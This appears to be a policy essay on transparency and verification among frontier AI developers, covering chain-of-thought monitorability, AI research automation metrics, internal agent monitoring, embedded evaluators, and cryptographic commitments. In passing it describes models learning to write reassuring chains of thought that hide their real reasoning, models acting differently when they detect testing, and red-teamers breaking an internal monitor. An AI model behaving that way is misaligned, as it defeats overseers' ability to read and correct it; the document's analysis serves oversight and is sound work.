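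Six months may be too long to wait, since half-yearly reports were too slow to sustain cooperation in the earlier repeated-game example. Redwood partly addresses this by suggesting an extra review whenever a new method produces a capable model with much greater depth. Davies and Bearman would have developers report their indicators every quarter or with each new model.

Third, each company would publish a policy on designs that allow more latent reasoning. It would explain how the company identifies such designs, what evidence would persuade it that one can be safely monitored, and how it weighs performance against monitorability. Redwood also wants companies to reveal how much they invest in these designs, for instance by giving the rough share of research computing power and the number of researchers devoted to them. Rivals could then see a change of direction before it produced a model.

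### What rivals would learn and what an agreement could use

The companies already have the outline of an agreement. In its January brief, the Frontier Model Forum recommended four norms: publish evaluations of monitorability, avoid training chains of thought to "look nice", prefer designs that need text for long reasoning, and treat monitorability as an important safety feature. The second and third apply only "all else equal", and the Forum adds that other considerations may override its recommendations. Its example of a sacrifice is forgoing a change that would slightly increase capability but make the reasoning much less readable. A company would give up very little by doing so, and the norms hardly help when a less readable design is much more capable.

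The Forum also declined to recommend publishing raw chains of thought, because it feared companies would tidy them up for the public. Rivals could also use the text to train their own models, and it sometimes contains dangerous information that the final answer leaves out. Davies and Bearman would therefore limit access to qualified outsiders. METR has already examined raw chains of thought from internal models under agreed terms. Anthropic has said it would generally try to share architectural details with evaluators when those details are highly relevant to a risk assessment, but warned that they could leak.

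The next table shows what each disclosure would reveal and the agreement it might support. The right-hand column is inference, since neither Redwood nor Davies and Bearman drafted an agreement.

| Disclosure | What rivals could learn | Agreement it could support |
|---|---|---|
| Whether graders see the chain of thought | One training choice, or part of the recipe if the answer is detailed | A ban on penalising what a model writes there |
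| Scores for the four indicators | Little about how to build the model | A minimum standard of monitorability for release |
| Raw chains of thought, for qualified outsiders | Nothing unless they leak, then valuable training material | Shared testing |
| Architectural details, for qualified outsiders | Nothing unless they leak, then a great deal | Checks on a limit on depth |
| Depth as a multiple of an open model's | That the design has changed, and roughly by how much | A limit on depth, or a duty to warn before exceeding it |
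| Policy on latent reasoning | The company's conditions for switching | A promise not to switch without agreed evidence |
| Investment in latent reasoning | The direction of its research | Early warning, or a limit on that investment |

Depth is the best candidate for a numerical limit because companies can calculate it before training, with less room for dispute over tests. A limit on monitorability scores would address the concern more directly, but it would require everyone to use the same tests. Davies and Bearman left the choice of tests to developers, partly so that companies couldn't tune their models to tests they knew in advance. Negotiators would have to give up some of that protection to get comparable figures.

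A minimum score could also backfire, because a company under pressure to reach it might reward the model for readable chains of thought, which is the easiest way to raise its naturalness score. If the grader also penalized disturbing content, the model would learn to write clear, reassuring text that had little to do with its actual reasoning. Davies and Bearman expect such gaming to make the indicators inconsistent, for example by raising naturalness while detection gets worse. A rule against training on the chain of thought would address the cause, so a minimum score would be much safer alongside such a rule.

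Neither proposal would reveal the size of the monitorability tax, which is what a developer gives up by keeping its models' reasoning readable. Negotiators would need that figure to judge whether voluntary promises could hold, and the first company to build a good latent-reasoning model will probably be the first to know it. If the saving from latent reasoning were small, publishing it would reassure everyone. If it were fivefold, rivals would learn how much they were giving up by staying readable, and publication might start the race that the agreement was supposed to prevent. A company that found a large saving would do better to give the figure privately to a government or an auditor while the others still had reason to negotiate.

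## Disclosing how far AI does the research and which models run only in-house

In June 2026, Anthropic proposed that frontier developers build a way to slow down or pause together if AI began to improve itself faster than society could manage. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI*, the companies would first have to settle which conditions start or end a pause and who oversees it. One natural trigger is AI research automation, the share of AI research and engineering that AI systems do. But developers automate their research out of public view, often with models they haven't released, so outsiders know little about it beyond what the companies publish.

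### What an agreement on pacing would have to count

The think tank IFP proposes that a pacing policy identify the automated research activities that are likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. A company that exceeded a threshold would have an incentive to move people and computing power to other work, such as serving customers and building new applications. If the threshold were AI leading half of a company's research, the parties would need to know each company's current share and agree on what counts as research, as they would with a cap on computing power. They would also need to define what it means for AI to lead a piece of work.

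They would also have to make the limit apply from a model's first internal use. Suppose a developer finishes training a model in March, has it write code for the next model from April, and starts selling it in September. A limit that began at public release would miss five months of automated research, and the next model might be nearly finished by then.

### What developers have published so far

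Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argued that public benchmarks can't show how much AI speeds up AI development, and that measuring this requires direct evidence from inside the companies. Anthropic has since published more of that evidence than anyone else. On 17 September it released a prototype index of how much of its research and engineering Claude performs. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the scale, which the research organisation Epoch AI developed. The scale runs from AL0, where people work without AI, to AL5, where AI works with no human involvement. At AL3, AI collaborates, doing large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, AI "leads", meaning it can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.

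Anthropic examined its internal records, including Slack messages, and found that Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Claude led or collaborated on more than 90% of the work but did none of it fully autonomously. The company plans to publish these measurements regularly.

Anthropic has also reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's shared codebase in May. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors in October 2024 that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code, which engineers then reviewed and accepted.

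In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct the work and set the research priorities. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (September 2026) reports that people had to step in on more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that the agents completed successfully.

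Anthropic's safety policy contains a different kind of test, based on results. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* describes the threshold as the point where AI speeds up the company's research enough to make two years of progress in one. In its August risk report, Anthropic said it didn't believe its models had reached that point. On 9 November, it said in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that this model didn't meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. The next day, in a filing for its stock-market listing, it told investors that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that both statements can be true, since the card is about a single model and the filing is about where the research is heading. An agreement would have to specify which of these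 the test covered. The filing was also less voluntary than the index, because companies have a legal duty to describe their risks when they list.

Meta, xAI and the Chinese developers don't appear to have published any comparable measure of automated research.

### Why nobody can compare these figures

Take an imaginary research team whose work this week would have required 80 hours without AI. The team completes ten tasks:

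| Task | Hours without AI | AI's role | Code AI wrote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight small programming jobs | 24 in total | Leads | 8,000 of 8,000 lines |
| One experiment | 36 | Collaborates | 1,500 of 2,000 lines |
| Choosing the next project | 20 | None | No code |

Suppose that AI makes the programming jobs ten times as fast and the experiment one and a half times as fast. The week's work now takes $2.4+24+20=46.4$ hours. The company could truthfully publish any of these figures:

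| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Share of code AI wrote | 95% |
| Share of tasks AI led | 80% |
| Share of work AI led, by hours | 30% |
| Share of work AI contributed to, by hours | 75% |
| Increase in research speed | 1.7 times |

Under OpenAI's definition of a research intern, the most relevant task would be the experiment, the only one that would take a researcher several days. AI only collaborated on the experiment, so the company might reasonably answer that it had no such intern.

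The published figures differ in all these ways and in date. Google's 2024 figure is about code, Anthropic's index is about research work in August 2026, and OpenAI's claim is about capability. A company where AI writes 80% of the code could have automated less of its research than one where AI leads 26% of the work. It would therefore be a mistake to rank the companies by these numbers, and a limit such as "no more than 50%" would mean something different at each company.

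### Whether research has sped up as much as the shares suggest

In the example, AI wrote 95% of the code but research became only 1.7 times as fast, because people still spent 20 hours choosing a project. This is a case of Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering about what happens when part of a process gets faster. If AI speeds up a share $f$ of the original working time by a factor of $k$, the whole process speeds up by

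$$S=\frac{1}{(1-f)+f/k}.$$

If researchers spend 40% of their time writing code and AI makes that ten times as fast, research becomes about 1.6 times as fast. Even instant coding would raise this only to about 1.7, because the other 60% of the work would take as long as before. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Anthropic has run into this problem, with Claude now producing so much code that human review has become the bottleneck.

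By the same formula, if the index's 26% is a share of working time and AI sped up nothing else, research could become at most $1/0.74$, or about 1.35, times as fast. Doubling the speed would require AI to help with at least half of the original work. Most of any doubling would therefore have to come from the much larger share of work where Claude collaborates, or from causes other than AI.

The best outside evidence comes from METR. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR analysed internal data that Anthropic provided from mid-August to late October, and interviewed employees. METR's best estimate is that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025 (quoted in Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). METR wouldn't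 be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Much of the public evidence for this speedup comes from Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores, which has been rising 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause this.

METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, according to Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026). If the pace doubled and the effects of each cause add together, Anthropic would be improving its models at about 1.2 times the old rate without AI assistance. Staff also told METR that the gains come mainly from AI assisting people and less from its autonomous work, which fits the calculation from Amdahl's law.

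There are good reasons to be cautious about these findings. In a May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) found that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about risk, partly because the sample was small and people find it hard to judge how much AI helps them. The November report also draws on interviews and surveys, but METR calls them challenging to interpret and doesn't rely on them alone. Outsiders also can't retrace the reasoning behind the 80%. METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

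OpenAI, by contrast, attributes its own acceleration this year mainly to long-term investment in research and compute, and only partly to automation, The Free Press Journal reports. So rapid improvement in models doesn't by itself prove that AI did the research. On balance, the evidence suggests that the acceleration at Anthropic is real but much smaller than a reader might expect from the code figures. At the low end of METR's range, it would be modest.

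Anthropic used its own models to rate the work in its index, which adds another uncertainty. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that the company acknowledges the risk of having AI systems evaluate AI-generated work. If the rater wrongly counted as "led" one in ten of the other tasks in which Claude took part, a true share of about 19% would appear as 26%. But a constant error of that size seems unlikely. If Claude was already collaborating on much of the work in February, the same error would have produced a reading of several percent that month, and Anthropic reported less than 1%. The rise is probably real even if the exact level is wrong, unless the rating method changed in between.

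Companies also have reasons to distort these figures. One that is seeking investors may want its research to look highly automated, while one whose safety policy requires extra precautions above a threshold may want to report a figure below it. This autumn, Anthropic was seeking investors and had such a policy.

### A report that several companies could use

Business Today lists the lack of standard methods among the obstacles to comparable figures. A common report would need at least the following:

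| Item | What each developer would report |
|---|---|
| Task definition | A fixed list of research activities, each weighted by the hours a skilled person would need without AI |
| Rater | Who or what rated the work, and how often outside raters agreed |
| Human supervision | The share of work at each level from AL0 to AL5, and how often people stepped in |
| Compute | The computing power that research agents used, and the share that went to safety |
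| Interval | The same calendar quarter for everyone, with a fixed publication date |

Weighting tasks by hours stops a company from changing its score by splitting a job into smaller pieces. But once AI is cheap enough to run experiments that no one would have bothered with otherwise, those experiments would count as hundreds of human hours even if they taught the company little. Reporting such work on a separate line would keep it from inflating the main figure.

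Outside raters wouldn't have to reread everything. If the company let them draw a random sample of 400 equally weighted tasks, they could estimate a share near 26% to within about four percentage points. Even before any rival joined in, a developer could make the ratings more comparable by publishing fifty anonymised task descriptions with its own ratings. If a rival's raters placed twice as many of those tasks at AL4, readers would know that much of the difference between the two companies' headline figures came from the raters.

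The report should include how often humans help, because "supervises" can mean approving a finished result after two minutes or correcting the agent six times. OpenAI's admission about its four-to-eight-hour tasks is useful for this reason, and a company could easily make the same kind of disclosure every quarter.

Figures for compute need definitions as much as figures for work do. According to Mint, about 6% of the compute Anthropic used for AI research and development in the week of 13 to 20 July went to safety work. For research that AI itself carried out, the share was about 12%. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* describes the same compute as going to safety monitoring, a narrower activity. Anthropic calls its estimates conservative and notes that some safety research relies more on people than on computers. But one week can't show what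 is normal, and a company that knew which week it would have to report could schedule more of its safety experiments for that week.

When a company improves its definitions, it should report both the old and the new measure for at least one quarter. Otherwise readers can't tell whether a fall from 40% to 30% reflects a slowdown or the new definitions.

### What to disclose about models in internal use

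A developer that wants to support a later limit on internal use could publish when it began using a model internally, how extensive that use is, how much better the model is than the best public one, how the company monitors the use, and what has gone wrong.

The start date can be hard to define, because staff may test a half-trained version, then let one team use it, then give it to everyone. A company could report both the first day anyone used the model for real research and the day most researchers got access. These dates have become more important since Amodei announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for capability research. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that the company decides for itself which work counts as safety research, and that outsiders cannot see the dates of the other delay it announced, to a training run. A dated log would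 give an outside assessor a specific claim to examine, though it would not settle either objection, because Anthropic would still write the log.

Anthropic has reported that its most-used internal platform had about 30,000 agents working at any one time in August. The number of agents is at best a rough guide to how much AI is used, since one agent may run for a minute and another for a week. Compute or total running time would be harder to misread. Companies should also state how much of their internal use the figure leaves out.

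Anthropic's monitoring figures are unusually detailed. A monitor checks all of these agents' actions before they take effect. In August it analysed more than a billion decisions and blocked about one in 47,000, or at least 21,000. A second system reviews activity afterwards and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of those reach a person. Business Today reports that this system flags one or two in every 1,000 transcripts, so the agents must be producing 50 to 100 million a week, and people look at roughly one in every one or two million.

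A low blocking rate could mean that the agents rarely attempt anything forbidden or that the monitor misses many violations. To help show which, the company could plant known violations among the agents' actions and publish the share the monitor caught. It should also say which activities the monitoring covers. OpenAI's chain-of-thought monitoring wasn't running on the agents that attacked Hugging Face, and readers could not have learned that from a reassuring percentage for everyday research use.

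Incident reports would be more useful with the same context: whether the model was public or internal, whether the monitor was on, who noticed the problem and how long that took. Readers could then compare the number of incidents with the amount of use. Ten incidents in a quarter are far more worrying at a company with 1,000 agents than at one with 30,000, if both companies look equally hard for incidents.

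Including internal models can change estimates of how fast AI is advancing. According to 80,000 Hours, METR saw test scores for three internal Anthropic models that were better than any public model's. Mowshowitz thinks that, with these models included, one can no longer argue that progress jumped once, with the Mythos model, and otherwise continued at its old rate. Someone looking only at public models could still argue this. A pacing agreement based on public models could therefore rely on a trend that the companies know is out of date.

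### Which of these facts reveal a lead

Anthropic allowed METR to publish the overall rate of acceleration but redacted most of the evidence about what was driving it. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said this evidence is commercially sensitive and "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", as ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. The distinction makes sense because a rival can't learn from the number alone how to achieve a twofold acceleration. But the number may still help a rival by persuading it that heavy investment in research automation is worthwhile.

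The capability gap shows a company's lead most directly, and the date it began using a model internally hints at a lead until the model is released. The rate of improvement indicates how the lead will change. If a company improves twice as fast as its rival, its lead grows by six months of the rival's progress every six months. The share of work that AI leads is more ambiguous, because a laggard could have a high share by relying heavily on AI for routine engineering. Monitoring and incident figures reveal very little about a company's position, so they are the easiest to publish immediately.

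Companies differ in how much of this exposure they will accept. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham plot OpenAI's log-perplexity scores with a separate point for an internal model, so OpenAI's disclosure went beyond products that rivals could already test. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thanked OpenAI for sharing the series even though doing so had real downsides for the company. He also quotes Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the forecasting group AI Futures Project, telling OpenAI that it had shared more than Anthropic did. But Anthropic has published far more about what its agents do. Because the two companies have disclosed different things, outsiders still can't compare them.

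### Letting rivals use internal models

A proposal called internal model transparency goes well beyond disclosing statistics. A company that started using a model in-house would have to offer it to researchers at rival companies too. The aim is to remove a reason to automate research. At present, a company with an excellent private coding model can use it to build better models in every other area. If its rivals could use the same model, the company would bear the cost of developing it but share the benefit, so it might invest less in automating research and more in something else. AI progress would then slow without anyone having to define a dangerous capability or enforce a limit on the pace of research.

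Companies evidently value one another's tools. In August 2025, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude because OpenAI staff were using Anthropic's coding tool in the run-up to GPT-5. Shared access would also let outside safety teams test models before release, including prototypes like the one involved in the Hugging Face attack. Compliance would be fairly simple to check, since an inspector would only have to confirm that rivals could use the same model as the company's own researchers. The inspector would still need inside access, because the company might serve rivals a weakened version or charge an absurd price.

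The serious objection is that the rule would speed up laggards. Suppose the leader's private model doubles its research speed, while a rival's own tools make the rival only 1.3 times as fast. If the rival gets the leader's model and can use it equally well, it also becomes twice as fast as it would be without AI, a gain of more than half over its current speed, and the leader is no slower than before. The pace at the frontier falls only if the leader later cuts its investment, and it may not, because good coding models also earn a lot of money from customers. Even the idea's proponent expects it to speed up overall progress in the short term. A slowdown is also harder to negotiate when more companies have caught up.

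A more limited version would avoid much of this. A developer could give outside safety researchers monitored access to its internal models for testing and prohibit them from using the models to build their own. It could do this alone, though the researchers would still learn roughly how far ahead the company was.

### Publishing nearly all research

*AI 2040*, a scenario and policy plan from the AI Futures Project, goes further still. Under its "total research transparency", the public could immediately see almost every algorithm, experiment and training run at the frontier. Model weights, the adjustable numbers that training produces, would stay secret, as would some training data. The plan assumes a deal between the United States and China in which frontier research takes place in special data centres that both governments monitor. Anyone could request records or buy computing time there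 to run experiments. To make the weights hard to smuggle out, the data centres would limit all outgoing information to about one megabyte per second. Sending out a two-terabyte model would use the entire allowance for 23 days.

The main argument for public disclosure is that without it, governments will have to decide which AI systems are safe by asking experts who work for the companies they regulate. If the evidence were public, academics and competitors could find the mistakes. Cheating on a limit would also be much harder, since a company couldn't predict what thousands of outsiders would look for in its records. Companies would also have less reason to race. For example, a developer that made its models' reasoning unreadable to improve performance would lose the safety benefit of readable reasoning and have to share the performance gain with everyone.

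Publishing the research would give it to developers who are behind and to secret projects outside the deal. The AI Futures Project accepts this. It guesses that about 67% of algorithmic advances would leak under total transparency, compared with 47% if researchers worked inside a security boundary and published only edited reports, and 14% if they couldn't leave or communicate at all. By these guesses, even publishing only edited reports would give up much of the secrecy that critics want to protect. The project also sees some catching up as a benefit, because it would keep any one company or country from gaining overwhelming power. Its deal would also slow the discovery of new algorithms, leaving fewer to leak.

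If companies had to publish every result, they might stop looking for misbehaviour in their models, because they could no longer keep embarrassing findings private. Selective disclosure carries less of this risk, but it lets companies choose which results to publish.

How much harm either proposal would do by speeding up laggards depends on how hard they are already trying. Some defenders of openness think rivals will race about as fast as they can whatever they learn. Sceptics answer that even summary figures help rivals choose the right research and raise money for it. But total transparency relies on a deal limiting what everyone does with the published research. A company that adopted it alone would lack that protection, and its rivals could combine its methods with their own secret ones.

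## How outsiders can check what a developer discloses

Few developers will publish nearly all their research, so outsiders will mostly have to judge short statements without seeing the evidence behind them. Suppose a developer reports that it carried out four large training runs last quarter and that no grader saw the chain of thought in any of them. A rival would want to know whether the report is true, whether it omits a fifth run, and whether anyone has since altered the company's records, and no single method can answer all three questions.

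| Method | Is the statement true? | Is it complete? | Has the record changed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Yes, where they have access | Partly | Only if they saw the earlier version |
| Outside attestation | Yes, for the claims examined | Rarely | Only if the third party saw the earlier version |
| Staff interviews and whistleblowers | Often | Often | Sometimes |
| Cryptographic commitment | No | No | Yes |
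| Compute accounting | Partly | Yes, for chips the verifier knows about | No |
| Proofs of training data | Yes, for one model | No | Partly |

Outsiders can most easily catch changes to a commitment when the original was public. In 2023 Anthropic promised to define its fourth safety level by the time it reached the third. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that the company had removed this promise by the time it released Claude Opus 4 under third-level protections. The main version history didn't list the removal, though a marked-up PDF linked from the same page discussed it. Anthropic replied that its current policy does define capability thresholds for the fourth level. A journalist could trace the change because the old text was still available. Outsiders can't check private records, such as access logs, in this way.

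### Evaluators inside the company

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) calls embedded evaluators the key step in making any pacing commitment verifiable. He wants them to check whether a company follows its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess training processes as well as finished models.

Anthropic has gone furthest, announcing in October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. Six METR staff have company hardware, office space and internal systems roughly equivalent to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to a Reuters report carried by NDTV, *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. The team cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Otherwise, Anthropic employees may share information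 with the team as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026).

Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents and company practices. It can require redactions in narrow categories fixed beforehand, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified, provided it doesn't reveal what they cover. Other evaluators have less favorable terms. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. A tier between SecureBio's and METR's gives evaluators more information than SecureBio gets and lets them publish without approval.

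In November, OpenAI named its evaluators in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* and gave each a narrower job. Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months examining whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it. METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, and Transluce will spend six weeks judging the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests. Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz quotes the terms at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* and thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work.

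Depending on what each evaluation needs, the evaluators can see model checkpoints (saved copies from different points in training), source code, training data and monitoring systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. But Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, reports in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that OpenAI may withhold information from Apollo on grounds of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property, and that it selects the staff Apollo can speak to. Outsiders know least about the models that OpenAI uses only internally, and Transluce can't publish results about them.

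OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised employee-like access in September. Mikita Balesni, a safety researcher who has since left OpenAI, recalls asking colleagues why auditors were still negotiating over small improvements when Altman had already promised much more, and getting no good answer. The company told NPR that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026).

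Mowshowitz points out that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. This is probably the most important gap for a coordination agreement, because a rival considering a shared limit would want to know about OpenAI's compliance more than almost anything else.

### Who pays and who can end the arrangement

Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites* reports that METR takes no money from Anthropic or other AI companies and relies on individual donors, philanthropic organisations and public bodies. In August, METR announced that it had raised around \$71 million in commitments in six months.

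Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic will pay the consultancy Accenture to embed evaluators, while saying that pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least \$1 billion in this kind of work over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). In earlier rounds of outside testing, OpenAI paid testers or subsidised their computing costs and didn't tie payment to the results, according to the marketing firm Stan Ventures.

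Both programmes depend on the developer's consent. Apollo's and Transluce's assignments run for fixed periods, so OpenAI can end either one by not renewing it. Anthropic has voluntarily promised ongoing access, but it could withdraw that promise. An agreement between developers could remove this weakness by setting a minimum term and requiring each company to publish its reasons if an evaluator leaves early.

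### The comparison with bank supervisors

Amodei and Anthropic compare embedded evaluators to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks. A bank knows its own risks better than any outsider, and examiners on site can spot problems before they affect the public. Anthropic concedes that the comparison is imperfect, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*.

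A bank examiner works for the state, which can demand records and order a bank to change. METR works by agreement with the company it examines, and can do little about a bad practice except publish what it found. But METR is freer to publish than bank examiners, whose findings are mostly confidential. This matters for a coordination agreement because rivals cannot respond to a breach they never hear about. Having legal powers also does not guarantee that supervisors will use them. The Federal Reserve's review of the 2023 failure of Silicon Valley Bank found that supervisors had identified weaknesses but had not made the bank fix them quickly enough.

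Banks also get more examiners. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, thinks six people can't audit a frontier developer and would spend most of their time keeping up with its documents, though he would still rather have them than not.

An overseer is captured when it comes to serve the organisation it oversees. Payment is the obvious cause, as with the bond-rating agencies mentioned earlier, and critics of the new arrangements point to accounting firms. But an evaluator that takes no fee may still be captured because it needs access. METR's reputation and research benefit from working inside frontier companies, and the companies choose whom to admit, so METR could lose its next invitation if it writes a harsh report. Forbidding evaluators to own shares in the company,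 as Anthropic does, wouldn't help with this. Rotating the staff might help, and so might letting someone other than the developer choose the evaluator.

Companies worry most about confidentiality, with some reason. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers had probed its systems in May, possibly seeking access to frontier models. It believes they reached nothing sensitive. Anthropic withholds its architecture from evaluators partly because they may also work for other companies. Even METR researchers on other Anthropic projects can't see the embedded team's work.

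Such walls make it harder to check whether developers are keeping to an agreement. An organisation with staff inside both Anthropic and OpenAI is very well placed to judge whether the two are keeping to the same limit, but only if those staff can share their findings with each other. The developers could agree beforehand on the few conclusions the staff may share, such as whether each company stayed below a threshold, and keep everything else confidential.

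### Attestation from outside

An outside party could attest, without spending months inside the company, that the developer kept its rule about graders in all four training runs. METR tried something like this in early 2026 with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought. METR also stated that, except where the report noted otherwise, no additional redacted information was important to its conclusions. Readers can't check that statement themselves, but if they trust METR, they know whether a decisive fact is missing.

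The kind of evidence a developer provides also matters. For a 2025 review of an Anthropic risk report, METR received existing internal documents and written answers to its questions, and interviewed key employees. The internal documents probably deserve the most weight because they weren't written for an evaluator. Written answers are useful mainly because a false one can later embarrass the company.

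Readers also need to know who could have stopped a conclusion from being published. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the published account. METR disclosed this, so readers could discount the findings accordingly. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before evaluators publish them. This is sensible for a security flaw, but if the finding is that a company has broken an agreement, delay gives the company longer to benefit from the breach.

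Even an independent and honest evaluator can be wrong. The researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had six days on site and far more material than they could read, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. Apollo Research (2026) also warns that a model may behave well when it can tell it is being tested and differently in use. Apollo therefore wants access to models' internals as well as their answers.

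Evaluators can help check a developer's claims about a safeguard by trying to break it. METR reports that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring system and found new vulnerabilities. Preparing for a skilled attacker is much harder for a company than writing a reassuring document about its monitor.

### What staff can tell an evaluator

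An evaluator who reads only what the company hands over may never learn of a training run the company left out, but employees may know about it. Suppose 20 people worked on the run and each has a 5% chance of mentioning it in a confidential conversation. If the evaluator can talk to all of them, the chance that at least one mentions it is $1-0.95^{20}$, or about 64%. If the company approves only three of them for interviews, the chance falls to about 14%. These figures assume that each person decides independently, which they wouldn't if a manager had told them all to keep quiet.

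Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that employees help evaluators find their blind spots. She also objected that none of OpenAI's evaluators can read the company's internal Slack messages. Under Apollo's terms, if an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, which would probably make an employee with a complaint about management hesitate to contact Apollo.

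Apollo can't publish information from such conversations unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This stops evaluators from publishing rumours, but it also gives OpenAI some control over whether unfavourable information is published. However, Apollo may report that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explain how this limits its conclusions.

Some employees will speak only if the company can't identify them. In 2024, thirteen current and former employees of frontier developers signed a letter asking for a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with a company's board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation. Windows Central's *13 former and current OpenAI employees* reproduces the demands. InformationWeek's *OpenAI Employees Pen Letter Calling for Whistleblower Protections* reports that one signatory, Jacob Hilton, said an employee who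 discovers a broken commitment can report it only to the company itself. An embedded evaluator could be that independent organisation if staff could contact it without their employer's knowledge. A tip may be mistaken or malicious, so it should prompt a search of the records before anyone treats it as proof of a breach.

### Fixing a record without revealing it

That search is of little use if the company could have rewritten its records in the meantime. A cryptographic commitment guards against this. It uses a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short code. The same file always produces the same code, but changing a single character produces a completely different one. For a good hash function such as SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to find two different files with the same code.

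A developer could commit to a training log as follows:

1. It saves the log and generates a long random value, $r$.
2. It joins the two and computes the hash, $C=H(\text{log}\parallel r)$.
3. It publishes $C$ on a dated public page and keeps the log and $r$ secret.
4. Months later, it gives the log and $r$ to a verifier.
5. The verifier computes the hash again. If the result equals $C$, the log is the same one the developer held when it published the code.

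Rivals who don't know the random value $r$ can't work out the log's contents by hashing guesses. Without $r$, if the log contained only the words "graders saw the chain of thought: no", a rival could hash that sentence and its opposite and see which one matched the log's hash.

A hash tree lets a developer reveal one record and keep the others secret. With 1,024 records, the developer hashes each one with its own random value, then combines the hashes in pairs to get 512, then 256, and so on. After ten rounds a single hash remains, which the developer publishes. To prove that a record is in the tree, the developer hands over the record, its random value and ten other hashes, one from each level below the top. The verifier combines them step by step and checks that the result matches the published hash. With SHA-256, the ten hashes take up 320 bytes. Proving one record out of a million would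 take only twenty hashes.

A matching hash shows that a record hasn't changed since the hash was published, but not that the record was true or complete to begin with. A developer can hash a false log as easily as an accurate one, and can leave a training run out of the log. It could also publish hashes of two contradictory logs and later reveal whichever log suited it. To prevent that, an agreement could require exactly one hash each month, published on a fixed date and calculated partly from the previous month's hash. It would also have to treat failure to produce the random value needed to check a log as a breach, even if the developer says the value was lost.

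Commitments do make lying riskier if the verifier chooses which records to open. If 10 of the 1,024 records are false and the verifier opens 50 at random, it has about a 40% chance of finding at least one false record. If it opens 200, the chance is about 89%. The verifier still needs some way to recognise a false record, such as an employee's account or an electricity bill. But the developer would have had to decide what every record said before it knew which ones the verifier would open.

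### Accounting for every chip

Compute accounting is the best way to look for an undisclosed training run, because a large run needs many chips for a long time. A developer that has 100,000 chips for 720 hours has 72 million chip-hours to account for. If it declares 40 million for training, 18 million for serving customers and 7 million for experiments, the total is 65 million, and the other 7 million are unexplained.

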